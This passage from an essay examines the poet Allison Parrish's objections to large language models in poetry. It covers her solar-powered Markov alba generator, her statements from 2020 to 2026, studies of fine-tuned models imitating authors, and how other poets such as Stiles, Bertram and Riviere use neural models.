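The same study offers some support to Parrish's opponents. Even the least varied model rhymed 3,794 different words within two lines of each other, counted with the pronouncing dictionary Parrish used for *Articulations*. The models have large vocabularies but mostly don't use them. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *Making a Literary Future with Artificial Intelligence* argues that models have become more capable but "more boring" because of companies' decisions, including fine-tuning on human preferences. Lu and colleagues found that this kind of training lowered the models' originality scores by about 30%, which is consistent with that explanation. If it is right, much of the cliché comes from what companies do to a model after it has learned from past writing.

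Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon tested a different kind of fine-tuning in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025). They asked writers from leading creative-writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors, and gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same task. Then 159 readers, some with graduate training in writing, compared the passages in pairs without knowing who or what had written them.

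When the models worked only from a prompt, trained readers strongly preferred the human passages. The odds ratios were 0.16 for faithfulness to the author's style and 0.13 for quality, where 1 would mean no preference and anything lower favours the humans. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on individual authors' complete works, the ratios rose to 8.16 for style and 1.87 for quality, meaning trained readers now preferred the machine's passages. An AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones.

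This result challenges the view that LLMs are bound to write clichés. It is much weaker evidence against Parrish's claim about the past, because the task was to imitate an existing author, and a program that encodes the past should be good at that. The experiment used prose and did not test whether a model could write something no author had written before, which is what Parrish wants from a program. The result also strengthens the consent objection, because the improvement came from training on authors' complete works, most of them in copyright.

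If encoding the past is a fault in LLMs, it is also a fault in Parrish's books, whose sources are older than any chatbot's. The internet text used to train an LLM covers smartphones and gay marriage, while *Articulations* draws on verse that mostly predates the telephone. That verse also carries the prejudices of its time, as the withdrawn printing showed.

The main difference between "Tongues" and an LLM is how they use old text. "Tongues" picks the next line for its sound, so it can put a line about a prayer next to one about a parting, even if no poet would have connected them. An LLM on its usual settings tends to pick continuations that its training has made likely. Users can get odder results by raising the temperature, which makes unlikely words more probable, but the text becomes incoherent if they raise it too far. Parrish's criticism is a fair description of how companies set up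 chatbots, but it is too strong as a claim about what anyone could make with an LLM.

### The excuse to dismiss people

Parrish argued in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, that AI serves as an excuse to dismiss knowledge workers. A manager who wants to cut staff can say that software will do the work, whether or not it can. McNeil cites a similar argument by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, who compared AI to the consulting firm McKinsey because both let executives avoid accountability for layoffs. She also describes literary translators whose clients send them poor machine translations to correct. Correcting them can take longer than translating from scratch, and it often pays much less.

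Better models make the excuse for replacing people more convincing. In Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon's experiment, fine-tuning a model on one author's work and generating the text cost a median of $81, which they put at 99.7% less than a professional writer would charge. A publisher with those figures would have an economic reason to replace people and would no longer need a pretext.

This objection is about employers. It would apply equally to a Markov model if one could do a translator's job, and it doesn't apply to a poet who runs an LLM at home for poems that nobody was going to pay for. McNeil interviewed an artist who trained image-generating networks on his own drawings and photographs and called the results "remixes of my own brain". He used much the same technology as the companies, without taking anyone's work or job. A poet who pays for ChatGPT can separate the technology from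 the company less clearly, because the subscription helps fund the company whose conduct Parrish objects to.

Hollywood's writers treated the matter as an employment issue when they went on strike in 2023. Their union, the Writers Guild of America, demanded that studios not use AI to write or rewrite scripts. Under the contract that ended the strike, AI output doesn't count as literary material, and a studio can't require a writer to use AI, though a writer may choose to if the studio agrees. The union had also demanded that studios not train AI on its members' scripts. The contract didn't settle that dispute, and the union reserved the right to argue that such training is prohibited.

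## How far does the refusal go, and how do other artists differ?

Poets have no union contract like the screenwriters', so each decides individually whether to use an LLM. Parrish has mostly decided not to, but the reasons and the strength of the objection have changed from one statement to the next.

### Parrish's statements from 2020 to 2026

In the February 2020 interview in Judy Heflin's thesis, Parrish objected to poems made from Google's search suggestions while also working with Google on a model of sound and spelling. The two are compatible, because a model that turns sounds into spellings leaves the poet to decide what a poem is about. Still, the collaboration shows that Parrish didn't rule out all work with large AI companies. NVIDIA, whose chips most companies use to train LLMs, shows Parrish's *22 Compasses* (2019–2021) on its website under the label "AI-Generated Poetry".

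Parrish objected to the use of LLMs in art in a proposal for a 2021–22 residency at CultureHub, a New York arts organisation. Parrish wrote that models like GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020, cost thousands of dollars to train and emit untold amounts of carbon dioxide, and that "their use in the arts is ethically questionable". Parrish proposed building a "radically small language model" that ran on solar power.

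Parrish was more generous in *Five albas*, a short essay with poems for an online exhibition that opened in April 2023. The essay begins with the case against LLMs, including their cost, which she now puts at millions of dollars, a figure closer to the truth for GPT-3. But she then says that some artists use LLMs to make work she admires, and that there are "reasonable arguments" for their usefulness. She avoids them in her own poems because they erase two things she cares about, the way texts respond to other texts and the conditions in which someone produced them. By late June, when HOLO picked up the remark about corpses, Parrish was using much harsher language about LLMs.

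The thread in which Parrish mentions using large pretrained models "sparingly" is hard to place in this sequence because an ml5.js page for a fall 2024 NYU course quotes only one sentence of it, without a date. "Sparingly" implies some use, but Parrish doesn't name any poems there, and none of the books discussed so far involved an LLM. Parrish may have been including older tools such as Word2Vec, which Google had trained on a huge collection of news articles.

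None of these statements is a total refusal. The latest and most demanding is *Solar Powered Alba Generator* (Parrish, 2026), the abstract of a talk given in July. In it, Parrish writes that computers can help poets make language new without the environmental impact of "conventional 'generative AI'", and that this "can be (and must be)" how they do it. The word "must" appears to cover other poets as well. But the demand is about environmental impact, so a poet could in principle meet it with an LLM that used little energy.

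### The solar-powered poet

The machine Parrish proposed for the residency is now a handheld device that writes albas, poems in which lovers lament the dawn because they must part. A small solar panel powers its microcontroller, a simple computer on a single chip. The device has no rechargeable battery, so it writes only when there is enough light. The choice of genre is a joke, since the lovers want the night to last and the device can't work until the sun is up. Each time it starts, the device rebuilds its Markov model from its corpus.

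The chip, a Raspberry Pi RP2040, has 264 kilobytes of working memory. The smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million parameters. At two bytes each, these take up about 250 megabytes, roughly a thousand times the chip's working memory.

Parrish built the corpus from scratch out of albas and their French and German equivalents, aubades and *Tagelieder*, all in the public domain in the United States. Many had never been available as plain text. Transcribing a poem means reading it, so a slur like the one in *Articulations* would have been much harder to miss.

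Most sequences of words in a small corpus occur only once, so a Markov model trained on one often has a single possible next word and copies its source until it reaches a word with more than one continuation. One poem in *Five albas* includes "You will catch cold, and curse me", which Troilus tells Cressida at daybreak in Shakespeare's play, and another includes "the grasps of love", from the same speech. A reader can find both phrases with an ordinary web search, which is a good example of the conversation between texts that Parrish wants. The disadvantage is repetition, as in one eight-line poem that uses the phrase "when flocks, and herds, and concerns fail" twice.

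In these poems, Parrish also broke her rule against editing a program's output. She smoothed the transitions between lines, rewrote some phrases in more modern language, and changed pronouns to fit her "values of equity in gender and relationships". She eventually wants the lines to need only small changes. In the same essay, she had complained that the datasets behind LLMs conserve the status quo. Here a tiny model reproduced the attitudes of the old love poems she had chosen, and she had to correct them by hand, which was practical because there were only five short poems.

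The environmental argument is weaker than the literary one. In *Curatorial Statement*, the introduction to the 2023 exhibition, Brain, Nathanson and Piantella present the device as a way of paying attention to the energy that statistical AI uses. Parrish's essay put the carbon from training an LLM at "thousands upon thousands of metric tons". That was too high for GPT-3, whose training emitted about 552 tonnes according to a 2021 estimate by researchers at Google and Berkeley. It is about right for some later models, such as the largest version of Llama 3.1, for which Meta gave a figure of 8,930 tonnes.

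But a poet who uses an LLM doesn't usually train one. Google reported in 2025 that a typical text prompt to Gemini used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity. A thousand prompts would use 240 watt-hours, about as much as a laptop uses in five hours. Parrish could reply, correctly, that companies train the next model because they have paying customers, but one poet's share of that demand is tiny. The Markov model would also use very little power on an ordinary laptop, so the solar panel is better understood as a demonstration that computing needs energy, which anyone can see by carrying the device into the shade.

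### What Parrish teaches

Parrish also favours small models in the classroom, but doesn't leave out neural networks. NYU ITP's *Reading and Writing Electronic Text* describes a course by Parrish that covers both Markov chains and neural networks as ways of predicting text, as well as the ethics of computer-generated writing. A spring 2025 course on narrative included generating stories from simulations and from grammars, which are sets of rules for building sentences. An NYU ITP listing from October 2026 shows Parrish teaching the design of letters and pages with code. These descriptions contain no rule against using LLMs. The NYU course page that quotes the "sparingly" thread has sections on how LLMs work and on their climate impact.

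The 2024 workshop at the School for Poetic Computation shows Parrish's approach in more detail. The students pooled about 1,000 words each, then labelled the grammar of hundreds of words by hand, deciding, for example, whether "water" was a noun or a verb. They could then use the labelled words in Tracery, a free tool that fills the gaps in a template. Given the template "[verb] the [noun]" and two lists of words, it might produce "water the letter" or "forgive the kitchen".

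The students' poems depended on rules that a reader could work out. Charis wrote a poem as a to-do list. Each line started with an imperative such as "call" or "go", followed by words from the shared corpus. Madeline had a program build stanzas only from words beginning with a breathy letter (a vowel, Y, H or W).

SFPC presents the labelling as hands-on experience of the processes that build modern AI, which is only partly right. An LLM learns most of its grammar from unlabelled text, but companies do pay many people to write and rate example answers when they turn an LLM into a chatbot. Labelling a few hundred words gives a student some idea of how tedious such work is and how often the right label is a matter of opinion.

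### Artists who use larger models

Sasha Stiles, a Kalmyk-American poet, read Parrish's work while learning about AI and then took a different approach. As she explained in Scientific American's *Poetry was humanity’s first language technology. AI is the next*, she began in 2019 by giving GPT-2 lines of her own verse to continue. She entered "Are you ready for the future?" repeatedly with different settings and made a cycle of poems from 30 of the hundreds of results. Some of the output was beautiful, and some was misogynistic or pornographic. She then fine-tuned GPT-2 on a 200-page manuscript of her poems so that it would pick up her style and favourite subjects.

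Fine-tuning of this kind only partly answers Parrish's question about whose voices are speaking. At 200 words a page, the manuscript would have about 40,000 words. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on some 40 gigabytes of text, or well over six billion words, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Stiles's poems therefore made up less than one word in 100,000 of the model's training text. They had much more influence than that share suggests because the model learned from them last, but it had already learned English from the writing of strangers on the internet.

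*A Living Poem*, which Stiles showed at the Museum of Modern Art (MoMA) in New York until March 2026, continues this work on a larger scale. According to IBM, it draws on a custom language model, fragments of text-based art from MoMA's collection and years of Stiles's own writing, and rewrites itself completely every hour. Stiles considers poetry a technology, because people invented metre and rhyme to store important information before they had alphabets. On that view, AI is a natural next step for poetry, and poets have no more reason to avoid it than to avoid rhyme. But the comparison doesn't address Parrish's complaint about consent, because rhyme never required anyone to give their writing to a company.

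Lillian-Yvonne Bertram liked early LLMs for their oddness. In an introduction quoted in Reason's *'AI Bullshit' Makes Poets Mad*, Bertram recalls "uncanny and poetic slippages" and the feeling that the machine had read one's diary. This is close to what Parrish wants from a program. For *A Black Story May Contain Sensitive Content*, Bertram gave the prompt "tell me a Black story" to GPT-3 and to a version fine-tuned on the work of Gwendolyn Brooks, the first Black writer to win a Pulitzer Prize. The title echoes the warnings that OpenAI's software attached to some of its output. Bertram chose Brooks as deliberately as Parrish chooses source texts, but the underlying model belonged to OpenAI, which retired the original GPT-3 models in January 2024, so nobody outside the company can run them again.

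Sam Riviere wrote *Conflicted Copy* with GPT-2, without fine-tuning it. He gave the model a prompt that included a first word, asked for five or six words that could come next, chose one, and repeated this until he had a poem. He then added line breaks but didn't add or delete any words. With five options at each step, a ten-word line with a given first word could turn out nearly two million ways. Riviere therefore made many decisions, though he could only choose from the words GPT-2 generated. The title is the name file-sharing software gives a document that two people have changed at once. It suits these poems because nobody can tell whether a phrase began with the poet or the model.

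Ross Goodwin and David Jhave Johnston, whom Heflin also interviewed, trained neural networks on texts they chose themselves. In 2017 Goodwin drove from New York to New Orleans with a laptop connected to a camera, a microphone, a GPS unit and a clock. A network turned their signals into sentences and printed them on receipt paper. He had trained it on about 20 million words each of poetry, science fiction and what he called bleak writing. He found the prose choppy but published it uncorrected as *1 the Road* (2018), because he wanted people to see what machine writing looked like at that stage.

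Johnston did the opposite. For *ReRites*, he generated verse with neural networks and spent his mornings for a year, from 2017 to 2018, cutting and rewriting it into twelve volumes, a process he called "carving". His corpus included much contemporary poetry from the web, so an artist who chooses the training text may still not have its authors' consent.

| Artist and work | Who chose the training text? | What can the maker inspect? | Who edits? | Who gets the credit? |
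|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish, solar-powered albas | Parrish | All the texts and rules | Parrish, who hopes to do less | Parrish |
| Stiles, fine-tuned GPT-2 | OpenAI, then Stiles | Her own poems and the model's settings, but not OpenAI's texts | Stiles selects | Stiles, who also calls AI a collaborator |
| Bertram, *A Black Story* | OpenAI, then Bertram | The texts by Brooks | Bertram selects | Bertram |
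| Riviere, *Conflicted Copy* | OpenAI | The model's settings, but not OpenAI's texts | Riviere picks every word | Riviere |
| Goodwin, *1 the Road* | Goodwin | The texts, but not why the network chose a word | Nobody | The network, with Goodwin as "writer of writer" |
| Johnston, *ReRites* | Johnston | The texts, but not why the network chose a word | Johnston, heavily | "Human + A.I." |

An artist can control the training text without controlling the finished words, or the reverse. Riviere had no say in what GPT-2 learned but approved every word he published, while Goodwin chose 60 million words of training text and left the output unedited. Goodwin was as strict about not editing as Parrish was with most of *Articulations*, but he drew the opposite conclusion about authorship. By Parrish's reasoning, the credit and blame for the book belong to Goodwin.

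### Does staying away cost understanding?

A poet who avoids LLMs avoids complicity in them, but may end up criticising something she doesn't know well. Stiles told Scientific American that she wanted "to understand what it felt like to write using those models", and that writing around the idea wasn't enough. *Advice Concerning the Increase in AI-Assisted Writing*, on the blog of the poet and programmer Nick Montfort, similarly recommends that teachers explore the technology themselves, as well as reading about it, and put an explicit policy on it in the syllabus.

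Bertram's book is good evidence for the objection. Somebody has to ask an LLM for a Black story to find out what it will produce. Stiles learned about the misogyny in GPT-2's output by reading hundreds of its answers to a harmless question. Parrish argues in *Five albas* that big datasets favour dominant views in general. A reader could predict results of this kind from that argument, but not the details.

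Parrish's practice is a partial reply. Using a chatbot every day teaches a person how it behaves, but very little about how it works. A student who has built a Markov model, counting words and calculating probabilities to generate a sentence, will more easily see that an LLM also predicts text. Parrish has also trained neural networks, which most ChatGPT users have not. Stiles named Parrish and Goodwin among the people she read when working out how to begin, so Parrish's small programs have even helped a poet who went on to use LLMs.

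The reply has limits, because LLMs can do things that no Markov model can. They follow instructions, keep to a subject for pages and adjust their tone to the user. Most people use LLMs for these abilities, and a writer can't learn about them from a program that uses only the previous word or two. Parrish's "sparing" use of LLMs may have been enough for her to learn about them, but it is impossible to tell without knowing which models she used and when.

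Parrish hasn't entirely avoided helping AI companies, since she has worked with Google and released a corpus that any of them can use. She also hasn't asked other artists to stop using LLMs. If some poets test LLMs and publish what they find, others can learn from their books and spend their own time on dawn songs. This arrangement fits easily with the 2023 essay, which expresses admiration for artists who use LLMs. It is harder to reconcile with the "must" of 2026, because Bertram could not have questioned GPT-3 without the energy that OpenAI had used to train it.
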